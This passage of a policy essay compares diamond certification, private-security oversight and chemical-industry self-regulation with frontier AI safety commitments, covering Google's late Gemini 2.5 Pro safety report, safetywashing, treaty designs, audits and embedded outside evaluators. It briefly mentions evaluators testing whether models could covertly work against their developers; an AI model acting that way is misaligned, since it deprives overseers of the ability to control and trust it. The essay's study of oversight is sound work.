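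The meetings are also a relatively safe place to criticise a government. Most of the countries represented in the coalition are African, and JCK noted that some activists regularly risk their lives. Global Witness in London and IMPACT in Canada could leave and keep publishing freely, but a Zimbabwean group that left would lose one of the few places where Zimbabwean officials have to listen to it in front of foreign governments.

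Participation also gives the coalition access to places and records. RELUFA's *Without real, transformative change, KP reform cycle risks joining long list* describes how the coalition's delegates joined the review mission to the Central African Republic and saw conditions in the mining areas. In the Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition's *No remedy for a broken Kimberley Process* (2025), Bamenjo reported that some countries had gone 10 to 15 years without a review visit, when the maximum should be five, and that others submitted no annual report. He also said that some participants were trying to reduce civil society's part in oversight, so this access is not secure.

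### What a vote in ICoCA adds

If a human rights group learns that guards at a mine have beaten a trespasser, it can publish the victim's account, complain to ICoCA and warn the mine's customers. The group may never find out how the security company explained the incident to ICoCA, but civil-society directors on ICoCA's compliance committee can consider both accounts and recommend a response. Civil-society directors on the board can vote on whether to expel the company.

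The board's attendance rule also gives them some power to hold up a bad decision, whereas the coalition in the Kimberley Process can argue against a decision but not stop it.

Confidentiality limits what civil-society directors can do with this access. A director who thinks the board was too lenient may be unable to explain why in public. Outside campaigning is still useful even where civil society has a third of the seats, because a campaigner who obtained the same evidence independently could publish it.

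### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released its AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, claiming that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". It published no model card or other safety report at the time. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". But the company did not answer questions about whether the UK or US government's AI institute had evaluated the model (Nolan and Kahn, 2025, *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*).

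Tulsee Doshi, the head of product for Gemini, told TechCrunch the next day that the release was "experimental" and that a model card would follow with the full launch. But according to TIME, Google had made the model available to all its free users days earlier.

Google published a model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added 17 pages on specific tests, including the finding that the model had improved significantly at hacking but was not yet dangerous. The update mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them. A longer report appeared in late June.

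On 29 August the campaign group PauseAI UK released an open letter from 60 parliamentarians, some of them members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In PauseAI UK's *Letter to Sir Demis Hassabis* (2025), addressed to Google DeepMind's chief executive, they accused the company of failing to honour the Seoul commitments. They asked it to:

- treat any publicly accessible model as deployed;
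- set a timeline for publishing safety reports on future models;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that test each model, and say when they do so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul. It said its models undergo checks, "including by UK AISI", the UK's AI Security Institute, and that Gemini 2.5 was "no exception" (Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). Google then told TIME that it had given the institute the model only after releasing it publicly. It also named three other testers, Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

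### Did Google break the Seoul commitments?

Commitment I requires companies to assess a model's risks before deployment, and Google said it had done so internally. Companies should also consider "internal and external evaluations as appropriate", such as those by independent evaluators and home governments. Google's home government is the United States, so the commitment did not clearly oblige the company to involve the British institute before release.

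But an institute that receives a model after release can do little to prevent a dangerous launch. Google's first reply was also misleading, because it described the checks as "part of our development process", which most readers would take to mean that the institute had tested Gemini 2.5 before the public could use it.

The delay in publishing probably did not breach the wording of the commitments. The signatories affirmed the practice of reporting publicly on what their models can do, and commitment VII promises transparency, but neither sets a deadline for a particular model. But calling the release "experimental" was a weak excuse, because none of the eight commitments exempts an experimental model that anyone can use.

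The strongest allegation concerns commitment VIII, under which companies agree to explain "how, if at all, external actors, such as governments" take part in assessing risks. A company that used no outside testers could comply by saying so. For the first month, Google did not explain whether outsiders had tested this model, even when journalists asked. It clarified the British institute's role only in August.

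PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* calls this an explicit violation. Google could answer that the commitment does not require it to name its testers or give a separate explanation for each model. But the more natural reading is that the commitment applies to each model, since its purpose is to let people judge how each model's risks were assessed. On that reading, Google's silence until 28 April looks like a breach. The case is less clear after that date. The Seoul commitments do not name anyone who could settle the dispute.

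Google disclosed more about Gemini 2.5 Pro as the criticism continued, but in the replies that TIME and Fortune quoted, it accepted none of the three requests. If Google has published its reports more promptly since January 2026, that may be due more to California's SB 53, which now requires such disclosures at release, than to the letter.

### What outsiders can see

| | Diamonds | Private security | Frontier AI |
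|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can examine | Mines, miners' accounts and published trade figures | Incidents, victims and other witnesses | Public models and published documents |
| What others control | Inspection reports and access to mining areas | Company files and ICoCA's complaint records | Tests before release and models used only inside the company |
| Main obstacle | Violence, arrest and restricted access | Witnesses' fear of losing work or worse | The company decides what to disclose, beyond what the law requires |

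Diamond campaigners have often known about problems that the Kimberley Process would not act on. Ian Smillie, a campaigner who left the scheme in 2009, wrote in a commentary reproduced with the AFP report that the trade figures for Liberia, Guinea and Lebanon were far from accurate. He also said it was apparent by 2006 that smugglers were taking all of Venezuela's diamonds out of the country. More evidence would not have helped much in these cases, because the participants already had enough to investigate.

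Monitors can still have serious trouble getting access. IPIS reported that worsening insecurity in the Central African Republic had hampered monitoring by NGOs and the UN. In Zimbabwe, police and soldiers kept even members of parliament out of Marange when they tried to investigate mining contracts.

AI researchers face less physical danger, but they depend more on the company. They can test a model once it is public, but they cannot repeat the company's tests on earlier versions or examine a model it never releases. Nolan and Kahn reported Google's missing model card about two weeks after the launch because anyone could see it was missing, but nobody outside Google could tell whether its internal tests were any good. An employee might be able to, so SB 53's whistleblower protections could bring out more information than another open letter would.

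### The watchdogs' money, mistakes and motives

Governments fund some of the groups that monitor them. JCK reported that some members of the Kimberley coalition receive government funding partly because they take part in the scheme. This gives them a financial reason to stay, in addition to their public ones. IPIS, which gives the coalition logistical support, lists an EU fund as the source of money for that work (IPIS's *Kimberley Process Civil Society Coalition*), and the EU is itself a Kimberley participant.

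The coalition can still criticize the EU. When the 2025 reform failed, Bamenjo blamed vetoes on all sides, including the EU's. The coalition has proposed a trust fund with several donors and an "unfettered" budget, which would reduce its dependence on any one government.

Watchdogs also make mistakes. IMPACT claimed that its 2000 report was the first to link diamonds with the financing of conflict, but Global Witness had already done so in its 1998 report on Angola. PauseAI UK wrote in its letter that Google's first model card came "a month" after the model's release, but PauseAI's own timeline shows a gap of 22 days. In its background document, PauseAI also cut "internal and", the words that help Google most, from the sentence about "internal and external evaluations". TIME and Fortune both dated the May 2024 Seoul summit to February in their articles on the letter.

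These errors don't change the main facts, but PauseAI's shortened quotation made its case look stronger than it was. The group had an interest in the result. It wrote that it wanted to hold Google accountable partly to help pass future AI regulation, and its UK director, Joseph Miller, told TIME that voluntary commitments "are just not working".

Miller also said that PauseAI had focused on Google because DeepMind has its headquarters in London. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days late, the same delay as Google's first model card, but received no such letter. The number of public accusations against a company therefore partly depends on where campaigners live and which legislators respond to them.

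## Do these schemes change conduct or only improve reputations?

A voluntary scheme launders reputations if buyers trust its members more than other companies even though the members behave no better. The evidence that schemes do this is mixed. Fighting in Africa's diamond areas fell after governments began to apply the Kimberley Process, but about half of the measured effect comes from two countries whose wars were ending anyway. American chemical companies in a scheme without sanctions cut their pollution no faster than companies outside it.

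### Two kinds of laundering

Suppose clients pay extra for a certified security firm because they believe its guards are less violent than other firms' guards. If its guards are just as violent, the scheme has given the firm a reputation it doesn't deserve. To prove this, a critic needs evidence that clients trust the certificate as well as evidence of how the guards behave, because a certificate that everyone ignores doesn't mislead anyone.

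A certificate can be useful even if it changes nobody's conduct. If only careful firms join the scheme, the certificate helps clients find them. A scheme can also improve its members' conduct and still mislead clients, because a violent firm might become somewhat less violent after joining but remain worse than its uncertified rivals.

People launder illicit diamonds by obtaining valid papers for them. The Seoul commitments could make a company look safer than it is, but they involve no certificates that would let anyone launder an AI model in the same way.

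### How illicit diamonds get valid certificates

Smugglers can pass diamonds off as a neighbouring country's own. Global Witness' *Loopholes in the Kimberley Process* described smugglers taking millions of dollars' worth of diamonds from Venezuela into Brazil and Guyana, where the stones entered legal channels. Many smuggled diamonds have nothing to do with war, but conflict diamonds can be smuggled in the same way.

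Trading centres also mix stones from different countries, which the Kimberley Process allows. Dealers in Dubai and Antwerp sort diamonds by size, colour and quality so that cutting firms get a steady supply of similar stones. A mixed parcel leaves with a "mixed origin" certificate, which under the US Code of Federal Regulations (2012) need not name the countries of origin. Amnesty International's *Chains of Abuse* reported that the average diamond goes through this process five or six times before final cutting and polishing. Each export produces a new certificate that replaces the old one.

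The Kimberley Process considers mixed parcels of diamonds safe because every stone in them should have entered the trading centre with a valid certificate. This reasoning holds only if the stones that leave are the ones that arrived. A case study by ODI, a British think tank, noted that even the best dealer cannot tell stones from different countries apart once they are mixed.

In October 2014, researchers from Amnesty International watched officials in Dubai check exporters' paperwork. One outgoing shipment had more than ten import certificates and five invoices for local purchases. Officials said they checked about one certificate number in a hundred against their records. A trader could therefore put smuggled diamonds in a parcel, cite the certificates of lawful stones of similar weight, and probably escape notice. Their office hoped to check every number automatically in future.

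The director of the Dubai office also described a trader who tried to export a 100-carat diamond without proof that it had entered lawfully. Officials could have confiscated it but gave it back because he was a "known trader". Someone then smuggled the stone out of Dubai, and officials fined the company that brought it back with a certificate from Antwerp.

In May and June 2014, Belgian officials seized three shipments of suspect diamonds that had come through Dubai while the Central African Republic was under embargo. Kimberley experts studied images of the stones and thought it highly probable that they came from that country. At least some had reached Dubai with certificates from the Democratic Republic of the Congo, but Congolese officials suggested that smugglers might have swapped the stones in Dubai. Dubai officials questioned whether the diamonds were Central African. They accepted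 the local traders' explanation of an "honest mistake" and took no further action.

Nobody knows how much illicit material passes through mixed parcels, because participants do not have to report how many mixed-origin certificates they issue. Mixing was common in Dubai, where 510 of the 690 shipments that left in September 2014 were of mixed origin, but this figure does not measure how often traders abuse the practice. FATF, an intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering, found considerable risks in the diamond trade. AWDC, which represents Antwerp's diamond industry, objected in its *FATF Money laundering report* that the evidence came from volunteers and did not represent the whole industry.

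### What the 99.8% and 0.1% figures measure

Supporters of the Kimberley Process often say that its participants account for 99.8% of world diamond production. The figure has hardly changed as the scheme has grown. An undated EDGE Funders page gave it for 45 participants, Mining Weekly's *More than 99% of diamond trade is conflict free* gave it for 54, and it was still in use in 2026, when there were 60.

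An unchanging figure could be right, even though it looks suspicious, because most countries that joined late produce few diamonds. *Can International Initiatives Promote Peace?* (Binzel, Fehr and Link, 2024) tabulates participants' production from 2004 to 2013. Cameroon, which joined in 2012, accounted for about 0.001% of the total by weight.

The larger problem is that the 99.8% figure refers to the countries diamonds come from, not to the share that officials have traced back to a mine. A stone smuggled from one participant to another still comes from a country inside the scheme.

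The Kimberley Process says conflict diamonds make up less than 0.1% of production. It attributes this figure to its own estimates and the UN's, but its website gives no date or method. In Mining Weekly's *Bloody diamonds entering the market now only 0.2% of global supply*, the president of the World Federation of Diamond Bourses put the share below 0.2% of turnover. The Civil Society Coalition put it below 1%, as quoted in Rough & Polished's *Diamond market crash is Africa’s opportunity, not its crisis*. These are all upper limits, so they are compatible, but they range widely. In a $13 billion market, the limit would be $13 million at 0.1% and $130 million at 1%.

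Even a tiny share of world diamond production can pay for a war. Between 2004 and 2013, Sierra Leone produced only 0.36% of participants' diamonds by weight, and the Central African Republic 0.23%. If rebels profited from half of the Central African Republic's usual output, conflict diamonds would exceed 0.1% of the total.

The narrow definition of conflict diamonds also keeps the figure low. Counting Russian stones would raise the share from below 0.1% to about a third, based on the EU's estimate of Russian output. But if the 1990s estimate of 15% also counted only rebels' diamonds, the definition does not explain the fall since then. Either the scheme reduced rebels' sales or the wars ended for other reasons.

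### Did certification reduce fighting in Africa?

Binzel and colleagues tried to separate these explanations. They divided Africa into 10,128 squares, each about 55 kilometres across at the equator, and recorded which squares had at least one battle in a given year, from 1997 to 2013. In 689 of the squares, rivers were likely to carry diamonds. In an average year between 1997 and 2000, 8.6% of these diamond squares had a battle, against 3.6% of the others. Between 2002 and 2005, the figures were 3.8% and 3.1%.

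Comparing members with non-members could mislead, because countries choose whether to join the scheme. A government that already controlled its mines might have joined more readily, and its country would then have looked more peaceful whatever the scheme did. Binzel and colleagues avoided this comparison by predicting where diamonds would be from rock formations and the direction of rivers, which do not depend on any government's decision. They also measured each square's change over time, so lasting differences between squares, such as remoteness, could not produce the result.

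One study's main estimate is that the Kimberley Process reduced the share of diamond-bearing map squares where a battle took place by 5.5 percentage points in 2002–2005, more than half of the earlier rate. However, the wars in Angola and Sierra Leone ended in 2002, just as countries began issuing certificates. Without those two countries, the estimate falls to 2.8 points.

The starting year also matters. The published estimates measure change from 2001, when fighting was somewhat more common in diamond areas, relative to other areas, than in the previous four years. The table also shows the change from 1997–2000. Those figures come from subtracting one published estimate from another, so the table gives no margins of error for them.

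| Squares compared | 2001 to 2002–05 | 1997–2000 to 2002–05 | 2001 to 2010–13 | 1997–2000 to 2010–13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of Africa | −5.5 | −4.4 | −7.2 | −6.1 |
| Without Angola and Sierra Leone | −2.8 | −1.0 | −4.5 | −2.7 |
| Only squares in the same country | −4.5 | −2.7 | −2.9 | −1.1 |

*Change in the share of diamond squares with a battle, in percentage points, relative to other squares.*

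Every figure in the table is negative, which favours the scheme, but the effect outside Angola and Sierra Leone could be as small as one point in the first four years. Much of the later effect comes from more fighting elsewhere. Between 2002–2005 and 2010–2013, the share of diamond squares with a battle barely changed, while the share of other squares with one rose from 3.1% to 5.1%. Certification may have protected diamond areas, or the new conflicts may have started elsewhere for unrelated reasons.

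Diggers extract much of Africa's gold from rivers, as they do diamonds, but gold has no Kimberley certificate. Areas suitable for gold mining saw no comparable fall in fighting. This strengthens the case that the scheme caused the decline, rather than some general change in river mining.

The comparison with gold cannot rule out peace agreements as the cause, because a peace agreement reduces fighting wherever it was concentrated, and in several countries that was near diamonds. The test without Angola and Sierra Leone still includes Liberia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where diamonds had also helped fund wars. The scheme probably did reduce fighting, but probably by less than the estimated 5.5 points.

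The study also counts only battles between organised armed groups, so it would exclude police shootings of unarmed diggers, such as those human rights groups reported in Zimbabwe. The results therefore cannot show whether companies or governments treated miners any better.

### Responsible Care

The US Chemical Manufacturers Association created its Responsible Care programme in 1989 to improve safety and the industry's reputation. A gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people in 1984. The share of the public with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990.

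Every member of the association had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but the codes set no targets for pollution. Companies assessed their own progress, and no outsider had to verify it. One of the association's board members called its approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and it had not expelled anyone for failing to comply.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, studied 3,606 chemical plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They took emissions from a federal register, gave more weight to more toxic chemicals, and compared each plant's emissions with the amount typical for its size and line of business.

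Members polluted more than comparable firms to begin with. This could have distorted the results, because a dirty firm can often make cheap improvements that a clean one has already made. King and Lenox therefore adjusted for each firm's starting emissions, size and other characteristics, and found that members improved more slowly than non-members.

They also compared firms with themselves before and after they joined or left, to control for lasting differences between firms that the data did not capture. This comparison still suggested that members improved more slowly, but the result was no longer statistically significant, partly because few firms changed their membership. There is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not speed up its members' improvement, but only weak evidence that it slowed it.

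Members may have looked dirtier in the study than they were because they reported their emissions more honestly. They may also have made progress in areas it did not measure, such as preventing accidents.

The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. After 1990, non-members improved faster than before, while members improved at the same rate as before. One interpretation is that the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it. If so, comparing members with non-members understates the programme's benefits, because the programme led non-members to clean up too.

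King and Lenox did not measure whether buyers trusted members more, so their study supports only the part of the reputation-laundering charge that concerns conduct. Industry polls found that most people did not distinguish between chemical companies, which means any improvement in reputation may have gone to the whole industry.

### When does each side have the better case?

The sceptics' case is strongest when outsiders cannot see how companies behave and the scheme cannot punish them. Under those conditions, King and Lenox argued, a common standard can act as a "smoke screen" that makes good and bad companies look alike. It also protects members after an accident, because they can say they followed accepted practice. Bad performers have the most to gain from this cover and so have a reason to join, a problem economists call adverse selection. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry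 self-regulation of environmental externalities*, lists it among the main obstacles to self-regulation.

An industry's motive for creating a scheme matters too. Fishermen who agree to limit their catch suffer directly if the fish run out. Chemical companies joined together to protect their reputation, which a trade association can do by changing what people think without reducing pollution.

Defenders of self-regulation can cite the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which US nuclear operators set up to improve safety. King and Lenox cite research that considered it highly successful. The institute had few members, they faced little competition, and a government regulator backed it. It twice shared its assessment of a plant with the regulator, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King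 concluded that successful schemes need pressure from governments or campaigners and often use outsiders to check compliance.

Weak schemes can also improve. The trade magazine Chemical Processing reported that Responsible Care later added mandatory compliance and audits. According to the Tuck School of Business, a federal government report credited King and Lenox's research with directly helping the programme achieve its promise. Evidence that the programme did not work could therefore help improve it. It would take a new study to determine whether members' pollution fell faster after the audits began.

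ICoCA already uses outside audits and can expel members, so one would expect it to do better than the early Responsible Care did. Its complaint figures cannot show whether it does, because they cover only companies that joined. The incident reports that the Pentagon requires would be better evidence, because they also come from contractors outside ICoCA. Researchers with access to those reports could compare each firm's incidents per guard before and after it joined, using firms that joined later as a control group. They would still have to check whether firms simply reported more of their incidents after joining.

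### Is publishing a framework "safetywashing"?

Safetywashing, a term modelled on greenwashing, means gaining a reputation for safe AI without making the AI safer. A company would be safetywashing if it signed the Seoul commitments, published a framework and won the trust of customers, officials and employees, but developed its models as it would have anyway. The commitments have the features that worried King and Lenox: companies choose their own thresholds, judge their own compliance and face no expulsion. Researchers also have less data on AI companies than they had on chemical companies, because US law made chemical plants report their emissions whether or not they had joined Responsible Care.

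The best argument that these commitments change conduct is that a published framework gives outsiders a standard to hold the company to. Journalists could see that Anthropic had dropped its pause pledge, for example. Companies' frameworks also gave California commitments to make enforceable in SB 53, the law that the Midas Project later accused OpenAI of violating. A promise may therefore affect conduct later even if it changes nothing in its first year.

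This reply holds only if the framework is precise enough for a breach to be clear, outsiders can learn what the company did, and someone with power is willing to act. The reply is much less convincing when a company can quietly remove a threshold its model has just crossed. A company also gains trust as soon as it publishes its framework, while any penalty comes later, if at all.

Researchers could test the Seoul commitments better by comparing practices within each company than by comparing signatories with other AI companies. There are only twenty signatories, most of which signed on the same day, and the leading developers already differed from the rest before Seoul. The Seoul text covers assessing a model's risks before release, for example, but not how quickly a company answers users' complaints about harmful output. If the practices it covers improved faster after May 2024 than similar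 ones it leaves out, the commitments probably changed conduct. A company might have promised only what it already planned to do, so researchers would also need to know how fast each practice was improving before 2024.

Researchers could test whether signing the Seoul commitments makes government buyers trust an AI company more. They could give them two descriptions of the same company, identical except that one mentions the signature, and ask how much they would trust it with sensitive work. If the signature raised trust, but the practices covered by the commitments had improved no faster than other practices, the charge of safetywashing would be justified.

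## How could an agreement between states reach the companies that build frontier AI?

Governments could agree on limits for frontier AI and impose them on companies through national law, as they do with nuclear and chemical plants. They could instead run a supervisory body jointly with the companies, or let companies sign commitments themselves and hire auditors. In autumn 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. But both chose their own evaluators and can keep confidential evidence out of the published reports.

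### Inspectors in private nuclear and chemical plants

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons accept safeguards on all nuclear material in peaceful use. These are checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that nobody has diverted the material to weapons. A private company that makes reactor fuel doesn't sign the treaty, but its government makes an agreement with the IAEA and then requires the company by law to keep accounts of its uranium and admit inspectors. The inspectors compare the accounts with what they find at the plant.

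If the company hides nuclear material, its own government can punish it, while the IAEA deals with the government. The agency can refer a violation to the UN Security Council, but *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes that process as slow and contentious. The NPT also bars members from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards will apply.

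Under the NPT's main exemption, the five recognised nuclear-weapon states do not have to accept these inspections. AI negotiators could not copy this exemption, because a treaty that exempted the states most advanced in AI would leave out the companies it most needed to reach.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, is a closer precedent because it has no such exemption and covers ordinary commercial factories. Each member state must make it a crime for people and companies on its territory to do what the Convention forbids. It must also declare plants that handle more than set amounts of listed chemicals, and international inspectors visit some of them. The inspectors know which chemicals to look for and can measure them, but governments have no comparable list of dangerous AI abilities with an agreed way to measure each one.

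### Three designs for AI

A treaty that states carry out through their own laws would follow these examples. *Negative Human Rights as a Basis for Long-term AI Safety and Regulation* (2022) suggests that national courts and regulators should deal with companies, and that cases should go to the international level only if a state fails to do its part. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) adds an international agency that would audit compliance and might eventually send its own auditors into data centres.

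Governments, companies and civil-society groups could share the votes in a body like ICoCA. This body could approve auditors, hear complaints and write letters of good standing for government buyers.

Companies could also make a pact among themselves. *Coordinated Pausing* describes several versions, including one in which a single auditor tests the models of several developers, and all the developers pause if any model fails. This would address Anthropic's worry about pausing alone. But a developer about to overtake the others would have a strong reason to leave.

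| | Treaty and national statutes | Three-party body | Company signature and audits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who signs | States | Governments, companies and civil-society groups | Companies |
| Who inspects | National regulators, perhaps with an international agency | The body's staff and approved auditors | Auditors chosen by the companies |
| What follows a breach | Fines or loss of a licence; lost trade for a state that fails to act | Expulsion, and lost contracts where buyers require membership | Bad publicity, or a pause if the pact includes one |
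| Who can block action | The home government; any member state if decisions need consensus | Any one of the three groups, under a voting rule like ICoCA's | The company, by refusing access or leaving |

The treaty is the strongest of these designs because a company cannot opt out of a statute, but it is also the slowest to negotiate. Some company leaders say they want binding rules. Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for mandatory outside testing and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook*.

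### Certifying countries instead of companies

In Trager and colleagues' version of the treaty design, an International AI Organization (IAIO) would certify countries that had adopted the agreed standards and could enforce them. National regulators would still supervise the companies, so foreign inspectors would not need to see a leading developer's secrets. A country without a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to monitor its companies instead.

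One version of the standards would require every country to license:

- the development and release of models trained with more than a set amount of computing, for example 10^24 operations;
- companies that train models above a certain size;
- data centres above a certain capacity, for example 1,000 specialised chips.

Data centres would have to account for their chips, report when customers trained frontier models and turn away unlicensed developers. Trager and colleagues expected regulators to adjust the computing threshold over time. California's SB 53 has since set a threshold a hundred times higher.

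Suppose a country lets its developers train large models without a licence, and the IAIO withdraws its certificate. Certified countries would then ban imports of goods that rely on AI from that country, and could stop selling it advanced chips. Its companies would lose customers and supplies until their government enforced the rules.

Aviation already works somewhat like this. If a country's regulator does not meet international safety standards, the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar that country's airlines from operating in the United States.

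The IAIO could also make these trade bans a condition of certification. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major countries could start this arrangement and draw in others through trade. A government that failed to apply the bans would lose its certificate, so punishment would no longer depend on finding countries willing to act each time. But if one or two large markets left, many other countries could follow.

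### How the trade ban compares with Kimberley's

Like a Kimberley embargo, the AI trade ban would punish a whole country. An AI developer with excellent safety practices could lose its export market because its government had failed to supervise a competitor.

The AI import ban would be much wider than Kimberley's. Kimberley's controls end when a rough diamond reaches the cutting firm, but the IAIO's ban would extend to any product whose supply chain included uncertified AI. Checking this would be harder than weighing a parcel of diamonds, because a customs officer can't see whether the engineers who designed a car used a model from an uncertified country. Trager and colleagues concede that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to develop further. The ban on chip sales would probably be easier to enforce. Kimberley has no equivalent, since it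 doesn't stop anyone from selling mining equipment to an excluded country.

The proposal covers only civilian AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that exemptions for defence and national security recur in national AI rules, and that governments often do not publish the rules that apply instead. A company may sell similar models to businesses and armies, and if it moved its riskiest work into a defence project, a civilian inspector might never see it.

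### Reviewing a company against its own framework

Companies can invite outside inspection without waiting for a treaty, but AI companies have mostly inspected their own systems. Hans Blix, who once led the IAEA, compared the agency's inspections to those of a lift company, and observed that a sign saying the owner had inspected the lift might be less credible than one from the lift company.

In a third-party compliance review, an outsider checks whether a company follows its safety framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this from an adequacy review, which assesses whether the framework is good enough. A company with a weak framework could easily pass a compliance review. Anthropic and G42 had already committed to commissioning such reviews.

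The reviewer might turn each promise in the framework into a specific control. For example, if a company promised to test every model for its ability to help make biological weapons, the reviewer would list that testing as a control, then read the test records and interview the staff who ran the tests. An accounting firm would know how to examine records but might not understand the tests, so Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing the firm with a specialist evaluator.

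The most important choice is what happens after a bad result. In the least demanding version, the company publicly acknowledges that a review took place and delays nothing. In the most demanding version, it publishes a summary and holds back certain work until it complies in key areas, but the company has to impose that delay on itself.

Reviews also create risks. Homewood and colleagues cite a case in which someone from Amazon Web Services found a weakness during a security review and later used it to access data held by the bank Capital One. An AI company has good reason to worry that a reviewer could steal its model weights. It can limit and log what each reviewer sees, but every limit makes the review less informative.

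Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four levels of assurance to tell buyers and officials how much an audit proves. Auditors at the lowest level rely heavily on what the company tells them, while those at the highest could rule out serious deception by the company. The top two levels were not yet technically feasible in January 2026. Brundage and colleagues also want a body that audits the auditors and can revoke their accreditation, because a company could otherwise shop around for a lenient firm.

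### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Amodei pledged to embed independent evaluators at Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match him. Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Yet on 5 October both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said that account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval rights over whole reports.

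Anthropic's first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) said that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion in this field over five years. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* pointed out that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess. Accenture has many other clients, but it could still lose work if it wrote a harsh report.

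The arrangement with METR is more independent. From October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can demand narrow redactions. METR may criticise these publicly without revealing the redacted information.

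A separate METR investigation, which began before the pledge, shows how much redactions can matter. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its own early-warning threshold. Outsiders working from public documents could hardly have challenged the company on this point.

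However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to speed up too. That fear is reasonable, but the redactions mean readers have to take METR's judgement on trust.

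OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining whether models could covertly work against their developers, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

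Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but argued that it fell short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also found it much more restrictive than the promised employee-level access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group, told NPR that no assessor could read the company's internal chat and only two seemed to be allowed to talk to its employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work existed yet and that it expected to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

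Staff may also hesitate to speak. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that OpenAI dismissed three employees in October for breaking its rules on sensitive information, and that two of them believed the real reason was their communication with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Whoever is right, employees who have heard about the dismissals may be less willing to tell an evaluator about a skipped test.

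### What could inspectors control?

An AI company can use a model internally before releasing it, so a check at release would come too late for risks from that use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that unreleased models were behind much of the faster progress METR found at Anthropic. By contrast, a diamond has to cross a border before a foreign cutter can buy it, and a security firm needs a client before it can deploy guards. Recalling an AI model does not remove copies of its weights that someone has already made.

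Chips are the nearest equivalent to rough diamonds because they are physical, they cross borders, and few companies make them. Trager and colleagues suggest a registry that would record who owns each specialised chip. Officials could then notice a large undeclared stock, but they would not learn what its owner was training. Running a finished model also takes far less computing than training one, so chip controls would do little to stop people from using a stolen copy.

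Officials would learn more from licensing data centres, because operators would report large training runs before any product existed. But a developer might split a run between several small centres to stay below the reporting threshold. A company that owned its data centre would also be reporting on itself, so regulators would need to verify its reports, perhaps by checking that a declared project had run on the declared hardware.

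Denying market access works best as a penalty. A company that wants customers in Europe or the United States has a strong reason to pass an inspection there, but a ban on sales does not stop it from using a dangerous model internally.

A company's lenders, customers and public contracts could require it to carry insurance. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require AI suppliers to carry explicit cover for AI risks. An insurer could then charge more, or refuse cover, if a company would not accept an audit. Insurance should work better for ordinary accidents than for catastrophes, where the damage could exceed what an insurer could pay.

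Data centres therefore look like the best place to inspect, with access to chips and markets as the incentive to accept inspection. An AI agreement would probably have to separate the check from the penalty, whereas the Kimberley Process could combine them in one certificate.

### Large firms and China

Inspection is meant to restrain the companies that build frontier AI, but it could also protect them from smaller competitors. Homewood and colleagues note that some costs of a review are the same whatever its scope, so small developers may not be able to afford one. *Position* (2026), a paper on technical standards for AI, warns that they can entrench market concentration and shut out small firms and those from poorer countries.

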